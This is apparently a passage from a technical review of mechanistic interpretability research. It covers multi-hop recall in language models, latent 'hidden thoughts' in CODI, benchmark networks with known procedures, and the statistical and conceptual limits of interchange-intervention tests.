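Liu and colleagues use the term "layer-order inversion" for cases where a later entity becomes readable before an earlier one. In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions became readable more than a layer before the first bridge entity. On three-hop questions, the answer became readable after the first bridge entity but before the second in both models.

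The pattern is not uniform. Liu and colleagues report no inversion on two-hop questions, but that is true only on average. In Llama 3, more than a third of the individual two-hop questions were inverted. In GPT-J, the answer to four-hop questions appeared, on average, after all three bridge entities had become readable at the subject. That average covers at most 42 questions, because GPT-J answered so few correctly.

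Using the first readable layer also makes the results sensitive to false alarms. Patchscopes can produce random text when applied to early layers, and this text sometimes contains common names, such as those of countries and cities. If a common answer had an independent 5% chance of appearing at each layer, it would appear at least once in the first ten layers for about 40% of questions, even if the model retrieved it only in layer 20. Answers that are more common than the bridge entities would therefore seem to be retrieved before them.

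Liu and colleagues tried to remove such noise by discarding the 90% of generated descriptions that were least similar to the question. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the answer still came first, but the gap shrank from 1.37 layers to 0.17 with one version of the filter and 0.78 with another. The inversion probably does occur in many questions, but its average size depends a lot on the filter.

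### Recalling several facts at once

To explain the inversion, Liu and colleagues propose that a model recalls many possibly relevant facts early on and selects among them later. In what they call vertical recall, MLPs in successive layers retrieve facts about the subject at a single token, then facts about those facts. In horizontal recall, the model retrieves an answer at a later token from the words before it, even if it has not yet identified every bridge entity. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the information relevant to the answer.

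They express this as a mixture of routes. For a question with *n* hops that starts from the subject *e*₀ and ends at the answer *e*ₙ, the probability of the right answer is roughly

$$P(e_n) \approx P(\text{hops})\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(e_i\mid e_{i-1},r_i) \;+\; P(\text{direct})\,P(e_n\mid\text{direct}) \;+\; \text{other routes}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the relation in hop *i*, such as "capital of". The product means that every hop must succeed, so the hop-by-hop route gets less reliable as questions get longer. Suppose the model gives each route a weight of one half, each hop succeeds 80% of the time, and the direct route succeeds 30% of the time. With two hops, the direct route supplies about 32% of the total probability of the right answer. With four hops it supplies 42%, although it hasn't improved.

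This account explains some earlier results that a strict chain of hops does not. Liu and colleagues cite work in which models still answered certain multi-hop questions after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first hop. They also suggest that back-patching might help by strengthening the early recall of the answer instead of giving the second hop more time. But a mixture of routes is flexible enough to fit most results, so the important question is whether the model uses the early answer.

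Liu and colleagues added random noise to the subject and stored the resulting activations. They then put these damaged activations into a normal run, one token and layer at a time, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, damaging the last few tokens in early layers had more effect than damaging the subject token, especially on questions with more hops. In Llama 3, damaging the last tokens had much less effect than damaging the subject token.

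These results don't match the inversion very well. In Llama 3, the answer to four-hop questions appeared early, but the early activations had little influence. In GPT-J, the early activations had more influence, but the average answer to four-hop questions did not appear early. The noise also damages whatever a token has picked up about the subject, so the fall in probability doesn't show that an early copy of the answer was responsible.

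A more specific test would replace the early activation at the last token with one from a question that has a different answer, then check whether the model's output shifts towards that answer. Changing the bridge entity at the subject token while leaving the early activation in place would test the other route. The early answer may be a weak guess that the hop-by-hop route normally overrides. Liu and colleagues describe it as an intuition-like signal that can bias the final choice. The early answer can't affect the hops at the subject token, because that token comes earlier in the text and can't attend to the last one.

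Both models are also old and small. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Llama 3 from 2024, and Liu and colleagues say they lacked the resources to test larger models. Their results are good evidence against a general rule that every bridge entity must become readable before the answer, but don't establish how often current models bypass the bridge entity.

### A direct link learned from separate facts

A network can build a direct link between Dallas and Austin from separate facts, even without sentences that mention both cities. Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, trained small transformers on single hops and then tested them on unseen two-hop questions. In terms of the Dallas example, the networks learned that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, but failed to combine the two facts.

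To fix this, the researchers added training examples, which they call an identity bridge, in which the network only had to repeat the bridge entity, such as "Texas" followed by "Texas". The original training had not required the network to treat Texas as an answer and Texas as an input as the same thing. With the identity bridge, it could answer new two-hop questions.

The obvious explanation is that the network can now feed the result of the first hop into the second. But Lin and colleagues found that the remedy also works in a one-layer model with fixed, even attention, which has no second layer to use a bridge entity. Each input token in this model contributes a fixed score to every possible output, and the model adds up the scores. Made-up scores for the Dallas question show how this can work:

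| Input | Texas | California | Austin | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "the state containing" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| "the capital of" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 11 | 10 |

With only the first two rows, the top answer is Texas, so the model encodes which state Dallas is in. With all three rows, the top answer is Austin. The phrase "the capital of" only makes the model output a capital, and the small direct link from Dallas determines which one, so the model doesn't use Texas to find Austin.

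Lin and colleagues trace this link to a preference of training for weights that reuse the same pattern. In the one-layer model, training favours a table of scores *W* with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values and tends to be lower when rows resemble each other. Consider only the scores that Dallas and Texas give to the outputs Texas and Austin:

| Training | Without a link from Dallas to Austin | With the link |
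|---|---|---|
| Single hops only | Dallas (1, 0), Texas (0, 1): norm 2.00 | Dallas (1, 1), Texas (0, 1): norm 2.24 |
| With the identity bridge | Dallas (1, 0), Texas (1, 1): norm 2.24 | Dallas (1, 1), Texas (1, 1): norm 2.00 |

The identity bridge requires the input Texas to give a high score to Texas as well as to Austin. Dallas already gives a high score to Texas, so copying the whole pattern now gives the smaller norm. Lin and colleagues prove a version of this for large datasets with one relation per hop. In that setting, the one-layer model answers new two-hop questions correctly with the identity bridge but not without it.

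Larger transformers behaved much like the one-layer model. Their accuracy was nearly perfect with one type of first hop and fell as the number of types rose to nine. In an ordinary GPT-2, it fell at about the same rate as in the one-layer model. Starting training from smaller weights, or penalising large weights more heavily, reduced this fall in GPT-2. Either change also made the network's activation after "Dallas, state" more similar to its activation for "Texas", as it must be if "Texas" is a real intermediate value. A network can therefore learn a shortcut or something closer to two hops on the same task, depending on details of training.

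To test pretrained language models, the researchers fine-tuned several on single facts and then gave them prompts that left out the first relation, such as one asking in which city a novel "was born" without mentioning its author. When fine-tuning had corrected the answer to a two-hop question, it had also raised the probability of that answer for the incomplete prompt. This shows that a direct association had grown stronger, but not that the model used it to answer the complete question, because a model might also fill in the missing author and then do both hops.

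### A model with hidden thoughts

The models discussed so far must do all their hops in a single pass through the layers. Some newer models can take extra steps before answering without writing them out. One design, CODI, trains a network on worked solutions. The same network sometimes writes out all the intermediate values and sometimes instead produces a fixed number of internal vectors, known as hidden or latent thoughts. It is also trained to have similar activations just before the answer in both cases.

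Liang and Pan trained a small CODI model with three layers and six hidden thoughts on the arithmetic task described earlier. In that task, the input (3, 4, 5) leads to *s*₂ = 13 and the answer 16 (mod 50). A simple probe could read *s*₂ almost perfectly from all six thoughts.

They tested whether the model uses this value by changing one input, which made the answer wrong, and then restoring activations from the original run. When they changed the second input, restoring the activation at the marker that opens the hidden thoughts could bring back the right answer every time. Restoring the first thought worked about 80% of the time and the second about 70% in the earlier layers, but restoring later thoughts had no effect. When they changed the last input, restoring any thought had no effect, but restoring the activation just before the answer worked.

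They also swapped activations between inputs with the same last number but different values of *s*₂. The model gave the other input's answer in 90.1% of cases when they swapped the activation at the opening marker, 80.1% at the first thought, 71.5% at the second, and 0.5% at the fifth. Because the two inputs end in the same number, this swap alone can't show whether the swapped activation holds the intermediate value or the finished answer.

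The test with the changed last input fills this gap, because restoring the thoughts should have brought back the finished answer if they carried it. Together, the experiments are strong evidence that the model computes *s*₂ first and combines it with the last input just before answering, as the staged account requires.

The stages don't correspond to the hidden thoughts, though. The model has already computed *s*₂ at the opening marker, before it produces the first thought. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to the markers and all but one thought, accuracy was 80% to 97% with any one of the first four thoughts and 28% with the sixth. On this short task, then, the thoughts mainly store copies of *s*₂. This also explains why changing a late thought has no effect, since the answer position can still read *s*₂ from the earlier ones.

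With three updates, the order of the thoughts matters more. The value *s*₂ was readable early in the thoughts, and *s*₃ was most readable near the end. The most helpful restoration was of the early thoughts after changes to the first two inputs, and of the marker that closes the thoughts after a change to the third. This pattern is consistent with a step-by-step calculation, but in some training runs only *s*₃ was readable.

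### Longer chains and lost information

With four or more updates, the full sequence of intermediate values largely disappeared. Usually only the last intermediate value was readable, and sometimes the last two. With five updates, for example, *s*₄ was readable in the early thoughts and *s*₅ in the late ones, but *s*₂ and *s*₃ did not appear. Liang and Pan found similar results with 31 updates, and changing the number of thoughts from 1 to 20 didn't make more steps readable.

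Their explanation is that the task doesn't require the model to remember everything, because inputs that share a factor with 50 make different running values equal. If the last two inputs are 10 and 5, the running value *s* before them has no effect at all:

$$(10s+1)\cdot 5+1 = 50s+6 \equiv 6 \pmod{50}$$

A model that detects the 10 and the 5 can output 6 without doing any of the earlier steps. Most cases are less extreme, but information still disappears quickly. Only 20 of the 49 nonzero inputs share no factor with 50, so the chance that the last three updates all keep different running values distinct is about 7%. Liang and Pan call such a task compressible because a short summary of the early inputs, together with the last few updates, is often enough to find the answer.

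A prime modulus removes this opportunity. No input from 1 to 46 shares a factor with 47, so every update keeps different running values different, and the answer can depend on the whole sequence. With a prime modulus, the late intermediate value was no longer readable, and accuracy dropped. The table gives accuracy for three ways of training the same small transformer on sequences of up to 32 inputs. The second column gives the share of inputs that keep all different running values different.

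| Modulus | Inputs that preserve every difference | Hidden thoughts | No thoughts | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 34% | 91.07% | 45.62% | 100% |
| 50 | 41% | 43.95% | 25.81% | 100% |
| 46 | 49% | 16.74% | 5.93% | 93.60% |
| 45 | 55% | 67.05% | 39.94% | 100% |
| 49 | 88% | 19.97% | 8.50% | 100% |
| 43 | 100% | 8.59% | 5.31% | 28.66% |
| 47 | 100% | 8.31% | 2.08% | 90.85% |

The share of preserving inputs doesn't explain every difference. The model did much better with 45 than with 46, probably because the size of the shared factor also matters. Almost every lossy update merges running values only in pairs with 46, but in groups of three or more with 45. With written steps, a transformer of this size solved most of the prime cases, so the task isn't too hard for one.

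Liang and Pan checked the explanation on a second task, which involved no multiplication. The model had to apply a sequence of functions, each of which maps any of 50 states to another. Again, in long sequences, only the last intermediate value was readable when some of the functions merged states. When none did, that value wasn't readable either. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of prime numbers.

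The missing trace for prime moduli is weak evidence about procedures, however, because the model mostly failed there. Its accuracy was 8%, and some of the successes probably came from very short sequences, so there may be no working method to find. The results for other moduli are more informative because the model often succeeded without showing the early steps. It may have calculated the last intermediate value from a few recent inputs or combined several updates at once, as a scan does. It may also have computed the early values in a form that the probes could not read.

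Even a full sequence of readable values wouldn't prove that a network computes step by step. Liang and Pan trained an ordinary three-layer transformer without hidden thoughts on the version with five updates, and its intermediate values became readable one after another, each at the position of the next input. But three layers can't carry out five dependent updates in a single pass at one per layer, so the network must have combined some updates or used the lost information. A five-layer version, which had enough layers for one update in each, showed almost no intermediate values.

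The readable values in CODI also depend on its training on written solutions. Removing the signal that aligns the two kinds of run left the pattern in place, but removing the training on written steps as well made the late values disappear. A model's hidden thoughts may therefore reflect how it learned the task as much as what the task requires.

### Looped models

Looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly, can also take hidden steps. Zhou and colleagues trained some to simulate Mealy machines, and these kept up a step-by-step calculation over 32 symbols, whereas CODI rarely showed more than two intermediate values on long inputs.

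A difference in training could explain this. The looped models had one loop for each symbol, while CODI has to fit sequences of any length into a fixed number of thoughts. Its training also doesn't assign particular thoughts to particular steps. The tasks differed as well, so the comparison doesn't show that looping itself makes a model work step by step.

Other results on hidden reasoning are mixed. Liang and Pan cite one 2025 study that found alternating phases of storage and computation in a model with hidden thoughts, another that found shortcuts, and a third that got inconsistent results from probes on a looped transformer. They leave open whether compressibility has the same effect in looped models. Researchers could test this by training CODI and a looped model on the same task with a prime modulus, using sequences short enough for both to solve, and then replacing an intermediate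 value halfway through. If both models work step by step, every later value should change as the task's formula predicts.

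## Checking the tests on networks whose procedure is known

When researchers test a language model for ordered stages, they can't look up whether the result is correct. The test might accept a procedure that the network doesn't carry out, or reject the one that it does. Researchers can find out how often each error happens by running the test on networks whose procedure they already know. The test should accept the true procedure and reject other procedures that give the same outputs on normal inputs.

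### Compiling a program into a transformer

The surest way to know a network's procedure is to write it. Tracr compiles programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. Suppose a program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. An MLP can mark each x with 1 and every other token with 0, and an attention head can then average the marks. Since we know that the head reads the MLP's marks, we can count it as a false failure if a test finds no link between the two, and as a false pass if the test accepts a rival explanation in which the head ignores the marks.

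Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are exactly zero, and it never stores several features in overlapping directions. A method can therefore work on compiled networks for reasons that don't apply to trained ones. For example, setting an unused component to zero (zero ablation) changes nothing if it was already zero. That may be why Conmy and colleagues' circuit search did so well with zero ablation on two hand-programmed networks.

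### Training a network to have the right structure

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) turned the interchange intervention into a training method. During training, they swap the parts of the network assigned to a causal model's variables and adjust the weights so that the network gives the answer the causal model predicts. If the error reaches zero on every swap, the network matches the causal model under all of these interventions.

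They illustrate this with a small network that computes "x₁ and x₂", where each input is 0 or 1:

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \quad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \quad o = h_1 + h_2 - 1$$

The network outputs true if *o* is above zero, which is right for all four inputs. We assign x₁ to h₁ and x₂ to h₂. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying the source's first value should give "1 and 1", which is true. But the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05 and outputs false. Its output differs from the causal model's on 6 of the 32 possible swaps, so its IIA is 81.25%. After a single training step of this kind, the outputs matched on all 32 swaps, and the network was still correct on normal inputs.

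The method never swaps the parts that have no assigned variable, so it can miss their effect on the output. Suppose a network should compute 3*x* + 2, and does so by adding three parts that carry 3*x* + 2, *x* and −*x*. Only the first has an assigned variable. With *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 4 as the source, swapping the first part gives 14, as it should. But swapping the second gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of 5, although this part is supposed to be irrelevant. The usual test misses this because the second and third parts cancel when neither is swapped.

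Gupta and colleagues close this gap with a stricter version, which also swaps the unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. They used it to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 transformers with known circuits. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. They trained the 16 networks in their main evaluation until every swap in the validation data gave the required output. The weights of these networks resemble those of ordinarily trained networks much more than Tracr's do.

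When researchers already know a network's circuit, they can compare the components a search finds with the true ones instead of relying on faithfulness. On this test, ACDC clearly beat a method that learns a mask over whole components. Attribution patching came close to ACDC when it used integrated gradients but did poorly without them.

InterpBench is less suitable for checking interchange interventions. Its networks were trained on such swaps, so they will pass. They therefore can't be used to measure how often the test wrongly fails an ordinary network that has the same procedure in a less convenient form. Each network also performs only one task, so it is less likely to pack many features into the same space. The guarantee covers only the kind of inputs used in training.

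### One step per layer

Without changing the training method, researchers can also choose a task and an architecture that favour one step per layer. The task might be to combine a sequence of six rearrangements of three objects. Three objects can be rearranged in six ways, so a step-by-step network needs a table of only 36 pairs, which it uses five times. Memorising whole sequences would take 6⁶ = 46,656 entries. The order of the rearrangements matters, so the network can't just count how often each one appears. But it could still use a parallel scan, and adding a training target for each layer wouldn't guarantee a step-by-step procedure. Such targets determine the layer at which each running result appears, but a layer could still compute its result afresh from the inputs instead of from the previous layer's result.

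He, Jenne and colleagues (2026), in *MINAR*, studied a case with a stronger guarantee. They trained graph networks, which keep a vector for each node of a graph and update it in every layer from the vectors of the node's neighbours. The task was to find the shortest distance from a starting node. The classical Bellman-Ford algorithm does this by repeating one update at every node *v*:

$$d_v \leftarrow \min_{u}\,(d_u + w_{uv})$$

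Here *u* runs over the neighbours of *v*, and *w* is the length of the edge between them. Suppose the edge from the start to A has length 2, the edge from the start to B has length 7, and the edge from A to B has length 3. After one update, A has distance 2 and B has distance 7. After another, B's distance is the smaller of 7 and 2 + 3, which is 5.

The network had two layers, one for each update, and taking the minimum over neighbours was built into its architecture. An earlier proof shows that a network of this design must learn Bellman-Ford if training uses a suitable set of small graphs and penalises large weights. The weights came from training, as in an ordinary network, but the penalty made this network unusually sparse.

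He and colleagues searched the network's 18,240 connections and found exactly the ten that the theory predicts. On graphs of up to 200 nodes, these ten alone had a relative error score of 0.0545, compared with 0.0578 for the whole network. Removing them raised the score to about 21,871. The search clearly succeeded, but the task was easy, because picking the connections with the largest weights found the same circuit. The researchers also didn't swap any intermediate distances. In the example, changing A's distance from 2 to 1 after the first layer should change B's final distance from 5 to 4. Changing it to 6 should make B's distance 7, because the direct edge is then shorter.

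The network worked on new graphs after about 1,000 rounds of training, but the ten connections in the final circuit didn't work on their own until about round 3,000. In between, the network relied on a larger circuit. Someone who looked only for those ten connections at round 1,000 would have wrongly concluded that the network had no general method.

A second network shows why training on a task doesn't make the procedure known. He and colleagues also trained it to predict which nodes are reachable from the start, a task whose textbook method is breadth-first search. It was right on every test graph, but its circuit had only 11 connections and was almost identical to the one for distances. The network multiplied its distance estimate by −0.2927 and added 2.6463, so it classified a node as reachable if the estimated distance was small enough. This shortcut should fail on a graph with very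 long edges, because the network would classify distant but reachable nodes as unreachable.

### Checking each stage and the whole chain

Palumbo and colleagues worked with less certainty, since they trained their 2-SAT network in the ordinary way and had to infer its procedure. They wrote the procedure as a program and defined two translations for each stage, one from the network's activations to the program's values and one back. They then asked four questions:

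- Given the network's own input to a stage, does the program get the same result for that stage?
- If the program runs from the beginning, does it still match the network at that stage?
- Does the network's answer stay the same if the program replaces that one stage?
- Does it stay the same if the program replaces everything up to and including that stage?

The second and fourth questions can reveal compounding errors. If each of ten stages independently goes wrong in 1% of cases, at least one goes wrong in about 10%.

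The program parses the formula, tries assignments, and answers "satisfiable" if any of 34 neurons responds. Palumbo and colleagues described these neurons in two ways. In the simple description, a neuron responds if at least one of a certain set of assignments satisfies the formula. The detailed description also allows for assignments that make the neuron less likely to respond. The table gives the error rates when the program runs from the beginning.

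| Up to this stage | Program's values differ from the network's | Network's answer changes after replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 0.004% | 4.2% |
| Trying assignments, detailed description | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Trying assignments, simple description | 30.9% | 0.3% |

The simple description predicts the neurons less well but preserves the answer better, so a researcher who looked only at answers would have preferred the less accurate account of the network's internals. One active neuron is enough for "satisfiable", so a mistake about another often doesn't change the answer. The 18.2% is less bad than it looks, because a mismatch in any one of the 34 neurons counts as an error.

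The results depend heavily on the translations. The parser matched almost perfectly when "a or b" counted as the same clause as "b or a", but differed in 85% of cases when the order had to match. The replacements for the neurons also worked well only after Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to an unusually high value. Without that adjustment, replacing the neurons changed 25% of answers when using the detailed description and 13.5% when using the simple one.

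The same checks found a perfect match between the program and Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network. For the stage that combines the angles, however, the checks counted two sets of values as equal if both had the same effects later on. With the values rounded to one decimal place instead, the program and the network differed in every case. The perfect match is therefore weak evidence that the network computes the program's exact values.

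Some wrong accounts pass the test no matter how many swaps are made. Suppose a network stores 1/*x* and the account being tested is that it stores *x*. Each value determines the other, so swapping one has the same effect as swapping the other, and the right and wrong accounts get the same IIA. Palumbo and colleagues can separate them by allowing only linear translations, because no straight line matches 1/*x* at more than two values of *x*. That wouldn't help choose between 13 and 12 in the arithmetic example, because the values there differ only by an added constant.

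### Machines that give the same answers

In *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026) tried a technique from neural network research on simple machines whose full instructions they had. The machines read a string of As and Bs, or of 0s and 1s, and accept it if it contains an A or a 0. Besides their starting and final states, they have two intermediate states. In some machines, accepted strings pass through one of these states and rejected strings through the other, so the intermediate state already determines the answer. In others, accepted and rejected strings share intermediate states, and later steps determine the answer.

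The researchers measure "susceptibilities". They allow small random errors in a machine's instructions, give one input string slightly more weight, and calculate how the penalty for errors in each instruction changes. The results form a table with a row for each string and a column for each instruction. The researchers prove that when accepted and rejected strings use separate states, certain blocks of the table have rank at most 2, meaning every row in the block is a mixture of the same two patterns.

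They tested this on 38,019 machines that gave the right answers on a fixed set of strings. The machines with separate states formed a distinct cluster. In the estimated tables, every machine with such low-rank blocks had separate states. The method can also detect whether a machine treats A and B the same way as 0 and 1.

The outputs alone couldn't have revealed any of this. But the method shows where a machine determines its answer, not whether it looks up a value or computes it in stages, since a staged machine could have either kind of intermediate state. The machines are also tiny, and nobody had to find their components first.

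### How many swaps are enough?

Even a reliable test can mislead if researchers run it on too few inputs. Suppose a network and a candidate procedure agree on 95 of 100 independent swaps, using inputs held out from the search. The observed IIA is 95%, but the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 88.7% to 98.4%. With 950 agreements in 1,000 swaps, the interval runs from about 93.5% to 96.3%.

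These intervals assume that the swaps are independent. Ten inputs give 90 ordered pairs, but each input appears in 18 of them, so one unusual input could cause many failures by itself. Swaps that should leave the answer unchanged can also raise the overall agreement rate. If half of the 100 swaps are of this kind and all of them agree, the 5 failures fall among the other 50. The agreement rate on those informative swaps is only 90%, with an interval from 78% to 97%.

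Searching for an alignment causes a different problem, because the best-scoring site may have scored highest by luck. If none of 100 candidate sites in a yes/no task holds the value, each will still agree on about half of the pairs by chance. If their scores vary independently, the best site will typically score around 62% on 100 pairs. Reporting that score as if the researchers had chosen the site in advance would make a chance result look like evidence that the site holds the value.

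When researchers choose the best from a fixed list of candidates, they can correct for the choice by dividing the permitted error among the candidates. If the 95 agreements belonged to the best of 20 candidates, the lower end of the interval would fall from 88.7% to about 85%. This correction doesn't work for distributed alignment search, which adjusts a rotation continuously and so has no fixed number of candidates. The safe approach is to learn the alignment on one set of inputs, choose between layers and settings on another, and compute the reported score on a third set that was not used for either step.

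### Stopping early and hunting for failures

An ordinary interval is also wrong if researchers keep checking the result and stop when it looks good. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts intervals that remain valid however often someone checks. The simplest version spreads the permitted error δ over all sample sizes. After *n* swaps, the interval extends on each side of the observed rate by

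$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

The values of δₙ add up to δ, so the chance that the true rate ever falls outside its interval is at most δ. With 100 swaps and δ = 0.05, *b*ₙ is 25.9 percentage points, so 95 agreements show only that the true rate is at least 69%. If the researchers had fixed the number of swaps beforehand, the same kind of bound would give a margin of 13.6 points.

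A more efficient version calculates how much money a gambler would have after betting against each possible rate. If the gambler would have multiplied the stake by 20, that rate is no longer plausible at the 95% level. The interval of plausible rates shrinks quickly when the results vary little. For a 13-head version of the indirect-object circuit, Asiaee needed 102 samples to show that restoring the circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 for the simple intervals.

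Researchers may also want to test more of the swaps that are likely to fail. Asiaee keeps the overall rate correct by weighting each result by its probability in the target mix divided by its probability in the actual sample. Suppose difficult swaps make up 10% of the target mix and agree half the time, while easy swaps always agree, so the true rate is 95%. If researchers draw 370 difficult swaps and 630 easy ones, the plain average is 81.5%. Weighting the difficult ones by 0.1/0.37 and the easy ones by 0.9/0.63 brings it back to 95%. In one of Asiaee's experiments, testing more of the difficult swaps roughly doubled the number of samples needed to confirm a high rate, from 64 to 131, so this approach is more useful for finding failures.

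Every such rate also depends on how the swaps are made. Asiaee compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half of one layer's units. The two agreed on 99.0% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 68.9% when the chance was 50%. Researchers can't use a narrow interval to decide which of these tests suits their claim.

### A checklist of controls

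| Control | What a bad result would mean |
|---|---|
| Test the true procedure on a network built to follow it | If it fails, the test misses real procedures, and failures elsewhere mean little |
| Test the same procedure on a network built to follow a rival | If it passes, the test can't separate the two accounts |
| Repeat the search on a network with random weights | If the score is high, the search may be creating the result |
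| Swap parts outside the circuit | If the answer changes, some of the computation happens outside it |
| Compare single stages, then the whole chain | If only the single stages match, errors build up or the stages don't fit together |
| Count only swaps that should change the answer | If the score drops to chance, the uninformative swaps produced it |
| Use new inputs for the final score | If the score drops, the alignment fits the inputs used in the search |
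| Try longer or more extreme inputs | If the network stops matching the procedure, it may use a shortcut that works only in the usual range |
| Retrain from different starting weights | If only some networks pass, the claim holds for those networks and not for the architecture or task |

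## What a passed test establishes

Passing every control on this list does not prove that the network carries out the candidate procedure. A different procedure that nobody tested might pass too, and the alignment map might be doing part of the computation.

### Many explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for every explanation of a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

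They tried both of the usual ways to find an explanation. One is to find a circuit first and then work out what its parts compute. They found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate by splitting its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. There is often more than one way to split them. For example, a neuron that adds the inputs *a* and *b* has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It computes "*a* or *b*" if the boundary is at 0.5 and "*a* and *b*" if the boundary is at 1.5. Some of these descriptions fail because the values of later neurons must follow from the gates before them, but an average of 535.8 descriptions per circuit remained, or 45,543 in total.

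The other route starts with a procedure and looks for its intermediate values in the network. One way to compute XOR is to work out "*a* or *b*" and "not both", then check that both are true. Another is to work out "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", then check whether either is true. Méloux and colleagues tested both procedures and found 159 ways to match their intermediate values to neurons with an IIA of 100%. Both procedures had perfect matches, so someone who had thought of only one would not have known that the other fit too.

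The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. Among networks that were trained on a single logic gate and had at least one valid explanation, widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first route, and from 8 to 3,700 for the procedure-first route. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between a procedure and their neurons, and none had exactly one circuit description. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left the network less spare capacity.

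The problem is probably less severe for larger tasks than these counts suggest. A circuit with one extra connection counts as a new circuit, so many of the explanations may be nearly the same. XOR has only four inputs apart from noise, which gives 16 pairs of base and source, and each swap has two possible answers, so a wrong procedure can easily pass. The arithmetic task has 125,000 possible inputs of three numbers and up to 50 answers, so a wrong procedure is much less likely to match the network on every swap by luck.

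The same ambiguity can arise in larger networks. Méloux and colleagues trained one to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 circuits in its last few layers, the only part they searched. The whole network therefore has either no valid circuit or at least that many. More generally, according to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), there can be several alignment maps between the same two causal models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if a network and a procedure agree under every corresponding intervention, this may not determine where the network represents each variable.

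### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues allow for a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets us predict and control the network. They apply this view to the dispute between Makelov's and Wu's groups, since Wu and colleagues could defend their method as useful for prediction and control even if it sometimes misdescribes the mechanism. Physics has a similar case in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

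Méloux and colleagues found that people who want a unique explanation can't get one by choosing the smallest circuit. They also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They suggest requiring an explanation to cover all of the network's states and to give causal reasons for whatever it leaves out, and they recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

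A claim about ordered stages requires the surviving explanations to agree about the stages, but more than one explanation can survive. On the arithmetic input (3, 4, 5), for example, a researcher may be unable to tell whether a site holds the running value 13 or the product 12. Both accounts have the network combine the first two numbers before it brings in the third, so they agree on the order. An account in which the network multiplies 4 by 5 first would contradict that order, so the test has to exclude it. The two XOR procedures also have the same structure, with two independent gates feeding a third, although they differ in what the gates compute.

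### A translation that does the computing

Most of the swaps described so far used a linear alignment map, such as a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. The swap then becomes

$$h^{*} = \varphi^{-1}\big[(I-P)\,\varphi(h_{\text{base}}) + P\,\varphi(h_{\text{source}})\big]$$

where φ is any invertible function and *P* keeps the coordinates that supposedly hold the intermediate value. If φ is a rotation, this is the swap that distributed alignment search uses.

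Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on φ, every procedure for a task fits every network that solves it. The theorem has five assumptions:

- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as with all possible pieces of text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so every layer keeps all the information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would lead to it.
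- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable of the procedure its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these assumptions are easy to satisfy. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost certainly keep all the information about the input, ignoring rounding. The third can fail for language models with large vocabularies, but it seems to hold well enough in practice.

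The arithmetic task shows how the proof works. Each activation comes from exactly one input, so φ can replace it with a code for that input, repeated in every coordinate. With two coordinates for simplicity, the activation for the base input (3, 4, 5) might become (30405, 30405), and the activation for the source input (2, 7, 9) might become (20709, 20709). Replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (20709, 30405). This pair never occurs in a normal run, so we can choose which activation φ⁻¹ maps it to.

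The step-by-step procedure predicts 26 after this swap, so we choose an activation that makes the network answer 26. To show that the network multiplies the last two numbers first, we would need an answer of 45, and we would build another map that turns the same combination into an activation for 45. Both procedures get a perfect score on the same network. Infinitely many activations lead to each answer, so we can give every combination its own activation and keep φ invertible.

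In this construction, φ does the arithmetic and the network only converts the resulting activation into an answer. The swap would succeed even if the network had never computed 13 or 15.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss values that a network stores in a more complicated way, but if we allow every map, passing the test means nothing. Nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. Researchers had the same debate about how flexible a probe may be and didn't settle it.

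### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues tested whether such maps can be found in practice by training flexible invertible networks to serve as φ, first on the hierarchical equality task. With linear maps, the two-comparison procedure again fitted the early layers much better than the last one, but it fitted every layer nearly perfectly when the maps were non-linear. The finding that the network compares the pairs in its first layer thus depends on assuming that it stores the results linearly.

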